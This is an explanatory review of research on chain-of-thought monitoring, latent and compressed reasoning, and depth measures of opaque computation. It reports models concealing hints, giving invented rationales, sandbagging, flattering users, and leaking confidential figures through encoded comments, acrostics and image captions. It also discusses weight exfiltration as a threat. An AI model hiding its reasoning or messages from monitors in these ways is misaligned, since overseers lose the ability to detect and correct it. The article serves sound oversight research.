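# Compressed context, latent reasoning and the monitoring of AI models

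## Written reasoning and what overseers can read in it

Large language models are programs that continue text. Developers now train most of the strongest ones to write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. This text is called the model's chain of thought (CoT). It can be thousands of words long, and users often see only a summary.

Developers mostly use machines to read a model's written reasoning. A monitor, usually another language model, goes through the text and flags signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. OpenAI already runs such monitors on agents it uses internally. But written reasoning is slow and costly because a model produces it one word or part of a word at a time. Engineers have therefore developed ways to replace some of the text with vectors (lists of numbers), images, or extra computation that leaves no text behind. What overseers lose depends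 on what the text showed them, which in turn depends on how models produce it.

### From tokens to text and back

Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token it reads, then passes the vector through a stack of layers, perhaps 80 in a large model. Each layer changes the vector, and the result is called a hidden state or activation. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass.

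Each layer also uses information from earlier tokens, so the end of a sentence can depend on its beginning. The layer computes two further vectors for every token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. When a later token reaches the same layer, the model compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the values whose keys match best.

After its last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampling step draws one token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the hidden state is a vector of thousands of numbers. The model adds the token to the text, feeds it into the first layer and repeats the process.

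The cache preserves much of what the sampling step discards, but later tokens can read a cached result only at layers above the one that produced it. For example, they can read a result from layer 60 at layer 61 and above, but it can reach layer 5 only through a written token.

If a model must give the product of 4,738 and 629 immediately, its first token has to contain the correct leading digits. Those digits depend on carries from all the others, so the model has to do the whole multiplication in one pass through its layers. If it can write first, it can calculate 4,738 × 600 = 2,842,800, then 4,738 × 20 = 94,760, then 4,738 × 9 = 42,642, and add these to get 2,980,202. Each step is easy, and the model reads each result back in as input, so the next step can build on it using all the layers. In a model with 80 layers, a single pass can perform at most 80 dependent steps in sequence. Writing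 two hundred tokens raises that limit to 16,000. A strong current model may well get this particular product right without writing anything, but a single pass still has a limit, which harder problems would exceed.

The overseer gets something out of this too. If the second line read 94,670, anyone could see where the sum went wrong.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, turned this into an argument about safety. The paper has some forty authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Its argument has two parts, necessity and propensity.

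Many of the worst things an AI agent could do, such as secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, seem to require long planning. Long planning requires working memory to store intermediate results and use them later. In a transformer, any sufficiently long series of steps has to pass through the written text at some point, so some of the reasoning for a hard enough task must appear in the chain of thought.

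Even when a model's reasoning appears in its written chain of thought, overseers may not be able to understand it. Nothing in a transformer forces words to keep their ordinary meaning, so a model could in principle use them as a private code. Korbak and colleagues rely on the observation that models learn from human writing and by default keep using language much as humans do. They also concede that the chain might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous actions need very little thought. For example, an agent with access to a payment system could misdirect a transfer without much planning.

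Propensity is the looser claim that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Misbehaving agents have written lines as blunt as "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. This is partly because developers reward reasoning models mainly for good final answers and leave the chain largely ungraded, so a model gains little by making its chain look innocent. But a model can lose this habit more easily than it can lose a need to reason in writing. A training penalty on long chains might be enough to weaken the habit, and nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far came from habit and how much from need.

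Researchers can roughly measure how much a model needs written reasoning by forbidding that reasoning and testing what the model can still do. The usual measure is a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that the horizon without written reasoning doubled about half as fast as in an earlier estimate for software tasks with reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. Redwood attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to externalised reasoning. On that evidence, it looked fairly safe to assume that models would still need written reasoning.

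OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon without written reasoning at 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about three doublings, or three years of growth at Redwood's pace. The comparison with Redwood's pace is loose because the two groups used different problems. The Institute also warned that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, may have inflated the figure. The increase would still be large even if the figure were considerably inflated.

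Different kinds of compression weaken different parts of the argument. Looped models run their layers several times before writing a token. This lengthens the silent computation (measured as opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes precise), so fewer tasks require writing. Continuous thoughts feed the final hidden state of one step back in as the input of the next, with no token in between. A hard task still needs working memory, but that memory is no longer text, so the necessity argument no longer helps the overseer. Training for shorter chains mainly reduces the propensity to write reasoning down, since the steps a model drops first are presumably those it can do silently. When older context is stored as vectors or images, both parts of the argument still hold for new reasoning, but a monitor may have to judge a chain about material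 it cannot read, and a later investigator may find no lasting record of that material.

### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

Overseers need monitorability, which is the ability to detect a given property of the model's behaviour from whatever the monitor can see. Much of the earlier research was about faithfulness, or how far the written reasoning in a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, but this is probably the wrong thing to insist on for oversight.

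Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use long multiplication to illustrate the gap between faithfulness and monitorability. A model that has learned that 2 × 2 = 4 may skip that step in its chain of thought. The chain is then not fully faithful, because it omits part of the computation, but a monitor that has also learned this fact can still follow it easily.

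Even a chain that misstates where an answer came from can reveal that the model didn't get it by solving the problem. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gives an invented example. A model is given a maths problem it cannot solve, along with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its chain, the model mentions a dream about multiplying 8 by 2, returns to the problem, wonders what 16 plus 7 might be, and ends with 23. The dream is made up, but a monitor that has never seen the clue can still tell that this arithmetic has nothing to do with the problem.

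METR then tested the idea on real models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The researchers took maths questions with whole-number answers that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added one of 131 clues, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. For comparison, they collected runs in which a model solved a problem without a clue. They used OpenAI's o3 as the detector and gave it the question, the chain and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Some clues were so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to understand them, and chains often didn't mention them, but the detector still caught 99% of these runs on average. However, the models mostly ignored the clues until METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, and that prompt may have led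 them to mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

A chain of thought is legible if a reader can follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) pairs legibility with coverage, meaning that the chain contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. The standard example of illegible chains comes from *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which found that the open models R1 and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. It is unclear how serious this problem is. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of the R1 test that changed only the hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no chain scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in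 the earlier run. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from the way the first company ran the model.

A monitor can misjudge a chain of thought even when it is legible and contains all the relevant facts. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. On 59 new cases from one model, the jury gave the right grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, the analysed model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory and overflow. That is wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the string all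 stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, and two human reviewers rejected it. Judging whether a security analysis is correct is harder than spotting an agent that announces a hack, so the result shouldn't count against monitoring in general, but it does mean that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model.

Some researchers are more concerned about faithfulness than METR and OpenAI are. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions: the written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks, people can read it, it is faithful, the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning adds information beyond what the actions show. METR's results suggest that monitoring can work even when the reasoning is far from fully faithful, at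 least when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

### Two scores

Most measurements of monitorability use one of two scores. One is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines in its simplest form as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 50 runs and behaves honestly in 200. If a monitor flags 40 of the 50 and clears 180 of the 200, its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and its g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right in 80% of these runs but score zero. One that flags everything would also score zero, and one that flips a coin would score 0.25. METR's detector, with rates of 0.993 and 0.962, scores about 0.96.

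AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) suits tools that give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two cheating runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the cheating run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Researchers can compute AUROC without choosing a threshold, which is convenient but leaves out a decision that anyone using a monitor in practice has to make.

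A high AUROC can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, to tell whether a chain contained a given step of security reasoning, and got values between 0.84 and 0.98. But the hidden states came from the model rereading its own chain, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The results showed that the hidden states encode the text, but not whether the text reflected how the model reached its answer.

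### OpenAI's test suite

The most systematic measurements so far come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. Their suite has 13 evaluations of three types, across 24 environments.

In intervention tests, researchers change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Experts list these solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to detect something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a coding agent gamed its tests instead of solving the task.

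Intervention tests require particular care because a single run can't show whether the hint mattered. OpenAI samples each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hinted answer appears 24 times with the hint and 6 times without, the effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and only three quarters of the hinted answers in the first set are due to the hint. When the true effect is near zero, chance still produces small positive effects, and the monitor then loses points for missing an influence that never existed. In the original study, this made monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) seem to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to noise. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to compute the score. Under that rule, the late part of the run has too few valid problems to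 report a score.

The main finding has held up better. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one given only actions and final outputs. Letting the monitor reason for longer also helped more when it could read the chain. OpenAI called most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitorability was weaker in some tests and very low in the worst, Scruples, which tests reasoning about flattering the user.

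Longer chains were generally easier to monitor. This result bears most directly on compression, since much of the point of compression is to use fewer tokens. It also suggests that a developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar ability with more reasoning to read. Doing so takes more computing and, in OpenAI's examples, slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The estimate rests on one training run per model size, and one of the sizes was well off the trend. Asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped, though less when the monitor could read only the answers and not the new chain of thought.

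OpenAI also followed two large reinforcement learning runs and saw no meaningful loss of monitorability, but cautioned that much larger runs might differ. Nine months later it ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, which scored lower on chain-of-thought monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol for most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, and to a "reduced propensity and necessity" for putting reasoning into words. The 2025 argument relied on both propensity and necessity.

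Monitors with access to Astra's chain still did much better than monitors that saw only its actions. Action-only scores were higher for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had used acrostics and image captions. Most of the gap between the two models closed where Astra wrote longer chains. It remained on a few tests, including one in which a patient's stated opinion shifts the model's answers to health questions. In its chain, Astra gave a medical rationale that seemed independent of the patient's opinion, so the monitor had little evidence that the opinion had influenced the answer, however long the chain was.

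## What makes a representation opaque

GPT-6 Astra's medical rationales were opaque even though they were in plain English. People use "opaque" for text too clipped or garbled to follow, text that a company keeps private, and vectors that nobody can read directly. Overseers need a different remedy for each, because a remedy for one can fail completely for the others.

### Four problems with one name

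Terse text often comes from pressure to be brief. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a model that had to track coin flips. When its reinforcement learning penalised length, the model switched to abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was reasoning about. Someone who had read many such chains might still work out some of the shorthand, because the symbols are visible in the text.

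Withheld text may be clear to the company that holds it. According to Anthropic's documentation, developers see a summary of Claude's reasoning and never the raw chain. The summary comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the developer's program sends back unchanged on later turns. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes the same practice at two providers. OpenAI also encrypts the output of its compaction service, which shortens a long conversation so that an agent can continue. *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway*, a guide from the cloud hosting company Vercel, describes the result as the user's messages plus one "opaque" item that replaces everything else.

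The programmer Ronacher points out that hidden reasoning traces are just text. An outside investigator needs only the company's permission to read them. But customers can't tell an encrypted summary from an encrypted vector, so they have to rely on the provider to tell them which one they have.

Even the company that built a model may be unable to read the vectors it uses. Continuous thoughts have no inherent interpretation as text, according to *Ulterior Motives* (2026), and exist only in the space of numbers where the model computes. A vector that exactly matches a vocabulary entry can be translated directly into a word. For other vectors, researchers need a tool that translates hidden states into text or tests them for a given property, and the tool may be wrong.

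A model's readable text can also be a false account of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backward from 4, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model's invented reasoning could be detected from a map of its internal computation but not from its text.

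Newer models still conceal hints they have followed, and the models that follow hints most often aren't necessarily the most likely to conceal them. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, GPT-5.5 was the most likely to conceal a hint it had followed, but it followed hints only moderately often. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often and ranked in the middle for concealment. Even when a model conceals a hint, a monitor may notice that the arithmetic makes no sense, as METR's detector usually did.

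### What a token and a vector can hold

Vectors appeal to engineers partly because they can hold much more information than tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 8,192 sixteen-bit numbers has room for 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, as much as about 7,710 tokens. *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives figures of 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state. When the model picks a token, it discards information about the alternatives and how likely each of them was.

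These figures are upper limits, and how much of that capacity a model can use depends on how well one program encodes the information and how well another reads it. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) puts the capacity of *m* vectors at *m* × *d* × log₂ *B* bits, where *d* is the number of coordinates that can effectively vary and *B* is the number of distinguishable values in each. With only two values per coordinate, a vector needs just 18 of its 8,192 coordinates to hold more information than a 17-bit token.

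*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) tested how much text a single input vector can hold. It kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens nearly without error. But a model generates each token from the ones before it, so a mistake in the first or second can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) therefore lengthened the text one token at a time and stopped when it could no longer get a perfect copy. A single vector still yielded 1,438 tokens on average.

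That is less information than it sounds, because the model can predict much of an ordinary book unaided. The vector only has to supply what the model would otherwise get wrong. Tarasov and colleagues measured this contribution at 4,391 bits, about three bits per token. The vector's 4,096 numbers, at sixteen bits each, have room for 65,536 bits.

The model could do little with the stored text except recite it. When Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector into the context, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately, even though the original text was still there. When the model had to write its answers, it lost almost all its ability to answer. They conclude that the vector steers the model into reciting and doesn't give it information it can use flexibly. However, they had optimised the vector only for recitation, and a compressor trained to help with later tasks could do better.

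Text also carries far less information per token than it could. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), the facts an agent had to remember totalled between 110 and 281 bits, which a perfect code could fit into 7 to 17 tokens. Notes with one line per fact used about twenty tokens per fact. Some of that redundancy presumably lets a reader make sense of the notes.

The number of bits in a representation is a poor guide to its opacity. A symbol with a private meaning is opaque even if it carries only 17 bits. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much reasoning the model did before it produced the symbol or vector, and that amount matters more for the argument that hard tasks force a model to think in writing.

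### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, measures how long a computation can run without passing through anything that people can read. It uses a tool from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve.

A model's computation can be described as a circuit made of simple gates, each of which might add two numbers or apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that work in parallel don't add to the depth, so depth measures the steps that have to happen one after another, however many processors are available. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second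 and one in the third. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up.

Circuits of different depths can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table could replace any calculation, however long.

Researchers must then mark the points in the circuit that count as interpretable, usually the tokens that the model reads and writes. For each marked point, they measure the depth of the computation leading to it from earlier marked points. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth. In an ordinary transformer, every written token is a marked point, so the opaque serial depth is that of one forward pass over the longest context, no matter how much the model writes.

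For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand that the depth is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The smallest model has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each of these layers contributes 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole context of 32,768 tokens, and each layer contributes 181 steps. The remaining 48 steps come from turning tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token probabilities at the end. These are upper bounds because there is no practical way to find the shallowest circuit. The group also released software that calculates bounds in a few seconds, but these are about 28% higher.

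Deciding which points in the circuit to mark as readable takes judgement, and the result can depend heavily on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests. The first is whether a person or another model can answer questions about the reasoning from the content at a given point. The second is based on training. A point is more likely to be readable if developers trained it to imitate human writing or to look good to human readers, with little pressure towards anything else.

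DiffusionGemma, a Google model from 2026, fills a block with random tokens and then revises the whole block repeatedly, passing both the draft and a set of vectors from each revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) put its depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the vectors are opaque, and 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, whereas the model normally makes 12 to 16. The researchers lean towards the lower figure because the model performed just as well when they reduced the vectors to information about a few likely tokens, and those tokens were mostly guesses at the final wording.

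Even if every draft is readable, the reasoning between drafts may not be. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives 7, a reader can see that the model changed its answer, but not why.

### Redwood's version, NLS depth

In September 2026, Redwood Research published a rule for marking readable points that anyone can apply before training starts, using only the model's design and training plan. A longer paper followed in November. Outputs that pass the rule are called "natural-language-rooted", and the resulting measure is NLS depth, short for natural-language-rooted-node-separated depth.

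To pass, a model must first have learned to produce those outputs by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images as well as prose. Its developers must not then add outputs that it didn't learn this way, except for markers with a clear meaning, such as one for the end of a text. They also must not change the model so that it treats the text as another kind of data.

Redwood adds a safeguard that mostly follows from these rules. Training usually works backwards from a model's errors, calculating how a small change in each internal number would have helped. The safeguard is to avoid running that calculation back through outputs meant to be readable, because doing so is likely to turn them into whatever suits the later layers, and people may no longer be able to tell what they mean. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this because the calculation stops where the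 model picks a token.

For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the hidden state, *S* is the context length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms come from adding up long lists in each layer, several with roughly *d* numbers and one with *S* numbers, and the 17 covers smaller steps.

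A model might have 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and context length are 13 and 17, so each layer contributes 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps.

| System | Calculation | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning of any length that fits in the context | 60 × 86 | 5,160 |
| The same layers run twice for each token | 2 × 5,160 | 10,320 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | 1,000 × 5,160 | 5,160,000 |

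Doubling the number of layers doubles the first figure, while doubling the context adds only 60 steps to it and doubling the width adds 240. The formula counts extra loops the same way as extra layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* defends this, arguing that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

Redwood estimates that depth in ordinary models grows by about 22% a year, or doubles every three to four years. Looping a model twice therefore adds as much depth as three or four years of normal growth. A thousand continuous thoughts add ten doublings, or at least thirty years of growth. None of the open-weight models that reason in text has an NLS depth above 17,000.

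Figures from the two definitions are not interchangeable. Redwood's bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 and DeepMind's is 4,490, although both groups mark the same tokens as readable. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which can take several gates under DeepMind's rules.

### Hard cases

Garbled reasoning doesn't raise NLS depth, even if nobody can follow it, as long as the model drifted into it through ordinary training. An agent that replaces its old context with a summary, keeps notes or sends messages to other agents also stays at the depth of one forward pass, provided it does all this in words. Encrypting the summary wouldn't change the depth, because encryption affects who can read the text but not how the model computed it.

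Reasoning in invented symbols increases the amount of opaque computation. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes abstract chain of thought, in which a model reasons in extra tokens that have no set relation to human language. Like words, these tokens come from a fixed list and carry only a few bits each. But they have no history in human text, so a thousand in a row count as a thousand forward passes of opaque computation. Redwood considered a simpler rule that would have classed these tokens as readable, because it would accept any bottleneck narrow enough in bits.

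The two groups disagree about methods that feed the model a weighted average of several likely tokens' vectors instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these blends interpretable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged. Redwood considers them opaque because the model was never given such blends when it was trained on human text, and they have no clear equivalent in language.

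A model can also write ordinary text while passing information through a second, hidden channel. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) feed each new token back into the model together with the final hidden state that produced it. They note that total serial depth grows with the number of tokens, as usual. But one path now runs through hidden states from start to finish, so NLS depth also grows with every token.

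Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer, even though it updates a hidden state with each token it reads and that state never passes through text. A computer can get the same result by processing the tokens in parallel, with only a modest number of extra steps. This limits Mamba's depth because depth is a property of the function, regardless of how it is run.

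The number of loops per token isn't enough to establish a looped model's depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a model that runs up to ten loops per token but can store the results of only five. Loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored, so when the next token reaches loop 1, it reads loop 6's result. Hidden results can thus travel back to earlier stages without passing through text, and depth grows with the length of the text even though no token gets more than ten loops. Redwood accepts this argument.

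With vector memory, depth depends on the longest chain of memories. Each time a model reads a stored vector, computes with it, and stores another, it adds to the opaque computation behind the latest memory. The model's size doesn't limit how long this can continue. Redwood worries less about vector memory than about continuous thought because the loop is slower, and mentions a possible exemption for loops that run only once a day or once a week.

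An unusual case is a loop that passes its hidden states through text that looks like English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, one that turns a hidden state into text and another that reconstructs the hidden state from that text. An engineer could put both models inside a loop, so that the hidden state at the end of each pass is turned into text and then back into a hidden state that starts the next pass.

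Redwood still counts this loop as opaque. The training rewards text for carrying the hidden state accurately, so the words may become an arbitrary code. If the reconstruction were close to perfect, an engineer could remove the text to save time, and the system would work as before. By this standard, opacity depends on what the model uses the words for as well as whether people can read them.

### Weaknesses of NLS depth

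NLS depth doesn't account for how ordinary training changes the text. A developer could penalise long chains of thought until they became unreadable and still report the same depth. Redwood accepts this limitation so that the measure can be used before training. Redwood considered requiring chains to stay legible, but developers might then train their models to write reasoning that looks clean, which could make it less faithful.

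Another option was to require a model to work equally well when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning along the way. The rewriting would break most private codes. But nobody can run the test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and frequent rewriting would make the model much more expensive to run. Another problem is that a model with low depth might learn from a deep model's output how to hide messages in text, a skill it might never have developed on its own.

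The measure also overrates some operations that involve many steps but little computation. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a 100-step normalising routine twice in each of its 61 layers, for a total of 12,200 steps. The routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do dangerous reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition. Redwood is less sure about Kimi-K3, whose design partly resembles Mamba's. It finds the extra depth there somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers. Errors like these can distort a comparison between two ordinary models, but they are small next to a thousandfold increase.

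Depth can miss a good deal when agents exchange hidden states, because it follows only the longest path. A thousand agents working side by side may be no deeper than one. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* calls depth an incomplete proxy for this kind of communication and suggests also tracking the total arithmetic that connected models can do without passing through readable text. For a single model, that total is similar whether it reasons in words or in vectors, because even one forward pass over a long context involves a great deal of arithmetic. The total rises sharply once many agents pass hidden states to one another.

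## Reasoning in continuous vectors

NLS depth only shows how much hidden computation a design allows. A model still has to learn to use it, and this has proved difficult with continuous thoughts. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), the method that much of the later work builds on or competes with.

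### Coconut

A Coconut model reads a question as ordinary tokens. A marker then switches it into latent mode, where it uses its final hidden state directly as the input to the next pass instead of choosing a token. After a fixed number of passes, a second marker switches it back, and it writes the answer in words. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decided when to stop, which worked about as well as fixing the number of passes.

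An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it must be trained to use them. Coconut starts with written solutions and replaces them a step at a time. One problem asks what John pays per year to have his grass cut, if it grows half an inch a month and each $100 cut takes it from 4 inches back to 2. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. The model first trains on all four. Over the next three stages, two continuous thoughts replace the first step, then four replace the first two, then six replace the first three. The last stage removes the remaining written step, and the model must answer 300 straight after the six continuous thoughts.

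The training does not specify what the vectors should contain. The model is scored only on the text that follows them, so in the second stage a vector is useful if it helps the model write 2 / 0.5 = 4. The vector may contain something quite different from the step it replaced.

The backward calculation that training uses to correct a model stops wherever the model picks a token. Continuous thoughts have no such break, so the calculation can run from the answer back through every thought. However, training is slower because each thought depends on the one before it. Training with six thoughts takes seven passes in sequence. A written chain needs only one, since the training text already supplies every token and the model can process all positions at once.

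The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning and 16.5% for immediate answers. Coconut took 0.09 seconds per problem, while written reasoning took 0.26. On ProsQA, a logic test the researchers built, Coconut got 97.0% right and written reasoning got 77.5%. Each ProsQA problem lists about three dozen statements such as "Every shumpus is a yimpus" and asks which of two invented categories someone belongs to. The model has to find a route through the statements and avoid dead ends.

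Hao and colleagues believed that Coconut did well on ProsQA because it explored several routes at once. They interrupted the model after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. In one example, the most likely category after the first thought was "lempus", at 0.33. After the second it was "rorpus", on a different branch, at 0.87. The model could not have reached "rorpus" if it had followed only the "lempus" branch. The researchers compared this to breadth-first search, in which a program keeps many routes open and gradually drops the bad ones.

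The paper's control experiments make this less convincing. Written reasoning was a weak baseline on ProsQA, since GPT-2 scored 76.7% without any reasoning. When the researchers kept the staged training but replaced the continuous thoughts with identical filler tokens, the model still scored 96.6%. Filler tokens don't return any hidden state to the first layer, so the staged training seems to explain nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K, however, the model with filler tokens scored only 24.1%, ten points below Coconut, so feeding hidden states back did help with arithmetic.

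### Telling the vectors what to hold

If a Coconut model learns one stage badly, the error carries over into the next. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the stages with two tasks that the model learns at the same time. In the first, it writes out the steps and then the answer. In the second, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. In both tasks, the words "The answer is:" come just before the answer. An extra training signal pushes the hidden states at the colon in the second task, in every layer, towards those in the first. The researchers expected these hidden states to contain most of what the model had learned from its written steps.

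The researchers removed the last written step from the training data because the model could have copied the answer from it. With the full method, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K, very close to the 44.1% it scored with written reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 31.7% when the last step was left in, and to 24.5% without the matching signal. The gap was wider on Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 55.6% with the full method and 61.6% with written reasoning.

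CODI still doesn't determine which vector should hold which step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SIM-CoT* that a model can fail without that assignment. As they gave Coconut more thoughts, its accuracy generally rose until the fourth, then collapsed to 12.5% at the fifth. The vectors in the failed model had become almost identical. They still encoded numbers but had largely lost the plus and minus signs.

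Their remedy is to train the model with a second language model, called a decoder, which receives one vector at a time and has to write the matching step. If the third vector stands for 12 / 4 = 3, the decoder must write that line from the third vector alone, and training uses its errors to correct the vector. The researchers remove the decoder after training, so it adds no computation when the model is in use. Training with the decoder raised Coconut's score on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, just above the 42.7% for written reasoning in the same tests.

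### Mixtures of words and invented symbols

Soft thinking, which feeds the model a blend of token vectors, needs no training at all. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, weight each token's vector by the probability the model gives it:

next input = Σ *p*(*k*) × *e*(*k*)

Here *e*(*k*) is the vector for token *k*, and *p*(*k*) is the token's probability. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "add" plus 0.4 times the vector for "multiply".

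Such an average stays among the vectors the model already uses for words, whereas a hidden state may not. Zhang and colleagues argue that this matters most in models above about 7 billion parameters. Smaller models usually use one table of vectors for both reading and writing tokens, so their final hidden states roughly match the format of their inputs. Larger models tend to use separate tables, and retraining may not remove the resulting mismatch between hidden states and inputs.

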